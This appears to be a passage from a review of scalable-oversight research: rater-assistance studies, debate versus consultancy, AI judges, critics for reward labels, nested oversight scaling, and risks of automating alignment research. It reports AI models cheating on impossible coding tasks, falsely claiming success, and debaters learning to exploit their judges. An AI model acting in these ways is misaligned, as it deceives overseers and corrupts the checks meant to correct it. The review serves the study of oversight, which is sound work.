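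Recchia and colleagues then tried to help raters check a model's answers. They hired 106 freelancers in Britain to answer 48 two-option questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. For each question, raters gave a first estimate, saw GPT-4's answer with its reasoning, and researched the question online for about 20 minutes. The researchers told them that the model was usually but not always right. Half of the raters also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to test its answer.

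Raters with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both groups would have done slightly better by accepting every answer from GPT-4, which was right on 75% of the questions. The study was large enough to detect an improvement of about eight percentage points, so it doesn't rule out a small benefit.

More worryingly, doing research made the raters more confident in the model's wrong answers as well as its right ones. Many raters who found nothing against an answer took that as support for it. Experts reviewed the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong and thought that only 39% of its research suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert to the right answer. By contrast, the agents in the audit experiment gave experts a conclusion that contradicted the one on file, along with evidence for the new conclusion. Recchia and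 colleagues say their results provide little evidence about stronger methods such as full debate.

### Debate with human raters

Experiments on debate usually compare it with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for a single answer that may be wrong. The early results depended on what the judge could see. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in 2023, Michael and colleagues found debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates helped human judges and weaker models in the same situation, and helped more when the researchers optimised the debaters for persuasiveness. That year, Kenton and colleagues found that without hidden information, debate did not consistently beat a weaker model answering on its own. The early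 gains may have come largely from debaters quoting evidence that the judge lacked.

Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments. They used no hidden text. One pair concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement was that a ban constrained an existing market, and the false one was that the government funded exploratory research and then gave up. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, played both debaters, with three turns each of up to 100 words. Online participants without special knowledge chose a statement, read the debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. About half began with a false general belief, for instance that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

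| Condition | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 38 (41.3%) | 53 (57.6%) |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 45 (50.6%) | 52 (58.4%) |
| Consultancy | 80 | 41 (51.3%) | 39 (48.8%) |

In the first condition, 19 people switched from the wrong statement to the right one and four switched the other way. The improvement remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. Consultancy did not improve accuracy, but it raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100.

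A final accuracy of 57.6% is close to the 50% expected from guessing, and with 92 people the margin of error is about ten points. The participants started well below 50% because the researchers had written plausible falsehoods and chosen many people whose general beliefs favoured those falsehoods. Among those with a false general belief, accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, so most of them were still wrong after reading the debate. The debates evidently weakened people's lean towards the false statement, but the study doesn't show that people became good judges.

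The comparison with consultancy is weaker evidence than the comparison before and after debate. The two groups ended nine points apart, a gap too small to distinguish reliably from chance with samples of this size. The people who read debates had also started ten points lower, so they had more room to improve.

The second row of the table shows a test of whether a corrected belief carries over to other questions. After reading the debate about American policy, for example, a person might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. People were right 58.4% of the time, with an interval from 49% to 67%, which was not significantly different from guessing. Carro and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the benefit of debate appears to transfer, because this group's final accuracy was within a point of the first group's. But the interval for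 that difference extends about 15 points in one direction and 13 in the other, and neither group clearly did better than guessing. A study would need about 300 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a true accuracy of 58%.

Combining several people's answers helped more than letting them talk. The researchers later sorted people who had read the same debate into groups of three and took the majority vote. The majority was right in 31 of the 72 groups before the debate and in 45 (62.5%) after it. Giving confident people more weight raised the final figure to 65.3%. In another condition, 127 people read a debate and then discussed it in small chat rooms with a neutral coordinator. They were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

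### AI models as judges

People are expensive, so developers would like weaker, trusted models to do the judging. Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to several models. These are their results for models that had no instructions about what to believe:

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
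| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma, a small open-weight model, were statistically significant. Most of the models probably knew the facts from training data, so debate could add little information.

To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, the researchers also instructed models to hold a true or a false general belief. With a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20%. When the researchers pooled judges with true and false beliefs, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o improved significantly. The paper's title is therefore too broad. The researchers also told the models to answer from their assigned viewpoint and to revise it if the arguments were strong enough, and these instructions may have conflicted. A model that kept its false belief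 may only have been following the first instruction.

Panels of models showed the effects of judges making the same errors. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a unanimous verdict, discussion lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%, and voting panels of seven copies did not do significantly better than panels of three. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member panels of different models from 58% to 64%. The judges on these mixed panels were also told to play people of different backgrounds, so the gain may not come from the mix of models.

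### Critics and reward labels

A reward model or a rater in training has to say whether one answer is correct, which is a narrower task than choosing between two debaters. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate as a way to produce these correctness labels. A strong model wrote an answer and argued for it, and a second copy acted as a critic that could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. The baseline was a consultancy in which the first model also chose its own answer, so it never had to defend a claim it considered false. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual reasoning puzzles, whose answers a program could check.

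They scored the judge by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall into one score for correct answers and another for incorrect answers, then averages the two scores. If 70% of the answers are correct, a judge that accepts every answer is right 70% of the time, but its macro-F1 is only 0.41 because it never identifies an incorrect answer.

Debate raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models and made no difference to the other two. One of the three gains shrank to 7 points with simpler instructions. Where debate helped, it cut the rate at which the judge accepted wrong answers by 7 to 10 points, and the judge did not reject many more right ones. Accepting fewer wrong answers is more useful in a reward than rejecting fewer right ones, since rewarding a wrong answer teaches the policy to produce more like it.

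Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two critic-judge pairs where debate did not help, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the objections instead of testing them. The researchers say five pairs are too few to establish a rule. They also found that a single critique worked as well as a critique followed by rebuttals. In theory, long debates matter because each round narrows the dispute to a smaller question, but these judges could already see the whole answer and test parts of it. The researchers did not train a policy on the improved labels.

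### When the capability gap grows

The judges in these experiments were not far behind the debaters in ability. Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, studied what happens as the gap widens, using four games: debate, the party game Mafia, a search for hidden flaws in code, and a war game. They measured the gap with Elo ratings, which rank chess players by their results against one another. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary, debate succeeded most often at a given gap, but every method's success rate fell as the overseen system grew stronger.

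The study looked at nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. An invented example shows why this gives only limited protection. Suppose the rules of a game favour the overseer by 400 Elo points, so that it has an even chance against a model rated 400 points higher. By the standard Elo formula, an overseer facing a gap of 200 points succeeds 76% of the time. Every step must succeed, so two steps of 200 points work 58% of the time, compared with 50% for one step of 400. Eight steps of 50 points work only 37% of the time. If the total gap is 800 points, the best choice is four steps of 200, which works 33% of the time.

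### Research that AI systems do on their own safety

Some AI developers plan to use each generation of AI agents to do the safety research for the next one, with people approving the results. Four researchers at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) that this could give developers convincing but false assurance even if no agent tries to deceive them. They are concerned with tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding how far a laboratory test of honesty predicts what a model will do in the world.

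Their first argument is that training on human approval concentrates an agent's mistakes where reviewers miss them. Suppose an agent's work contains 80 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 20 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. They find 74 errors and miss 26. If training on their feedback removes all but 10 of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones, reviewers then find 11 errors, 85% fewer than before, so the work looks far better. But they still miss 19, only about a quarter fewer.

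Bowkis and colleagues also expect agents to make kinds of mistakes that people don't look for, and to write more research than people can read. They cite published tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success on such tasks 29% of the time. People can still detect many of these failures fairly easily.

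The second argument is about combining evidence. Imagine ten papers that each conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors were independent, the chance that all ten are wrong would be about one in ten million. If all ten rely on the same untested assumption, which has a 20% chance of being false, the chance is 20%. Agents built from the same model share training data and tendencies, so their papers are likely to share assumptions that nobody has listed. A reviewer could read only a few key papers, but would then have to trust whoever chose them.

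Bowkis and colleagues argue that debate and amplification don't solve this problem. Some of the small questions these methods produce, such as how relevant an experiment is, still require judgments on which experts disagree. The methods also assume that the answers combine simply, like the steps of a proof, but probabilities that depend on one another in unknown ways don't combine like that.

Human research also contains errors and shared assumptions, and science has progressed anyway. Bowkis and colleagues accept this, but they say that later experiments expose mistakes in science, whereas the first sign of an error in a safety assessment might be the release of a dangerous model. The audit-then-score results partly answer their concern, since agents exposed many mistakes that experts had missed. But the agents exposed only mistakes on which agent and expert disagreed, and Bowkis and colleagues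 worry most about those on which everyone agrees.

### Use by developers

No developer of leading AI models has documented using scalable oversight methods in production, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). Developers publish little about how they collect training judgments, so some may use these methods without saying so.

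AI companies do rely on AI systems to check the work of other AI systems. Bodkin and colleagues cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. They also quote a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher who says staff have no real choice but to ask a second copy of GPT-6 Astra to read what the first produced. Unlike debate or amplification, this practice has no procedure for turning the models' exchange into a question that a person can answer reliably. The companies also publish figures on how often people intervene in the agents' work, but these don't show whether the people who approve the work understand it.

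Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors pick pieces of work and require the staff responsible to explain them without help from AI. If the staff failed, work on that piece would stop until they could show that they understood it. Nobody has yet tested whether such audits would make approvals more accurate.

### Assistants that learn to win

The AI systems that helped raters in these experiments were mostly ordinary models following instructions. GPT-4 was not trying to convince the freelancers that its wrong answers were right, and Claude Opus 4.5 had never been trained on verdicts from the people who judged its debates. A developer who used debate to produce rewards would train the debaters on the judge's verdicts, and the debaters would learn which mistakes that judge makes, as policies trained on unaided raters' judgments do.

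In their review, Carro and colleagues mention three recent experiments that trained models in this way. Arnesen and colleagues (2024) found that judges became more accurate when debaters trained against copies of themselves. Kenton and colleagues (2026) found that models exploited the reward less when trained through debate than when trained in the ordinary way on AI feedback. Wells and colleagues (2026) rewarded debaters based on a weaker model's verdicts and got more accurate answers to mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

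All the accuracy figures in these experiments come from questions with an answer key. Bowkis and colleagues suggest getting closer to questions without one by using questions that are easy for a specialist and hard for everyone else, or research problems solved after a model's training data ends. They also propose telling one agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers while a second team tries to find them with AI help. That would test assistants that are working against the raters, but only on errors that somebody planted and could later point out.
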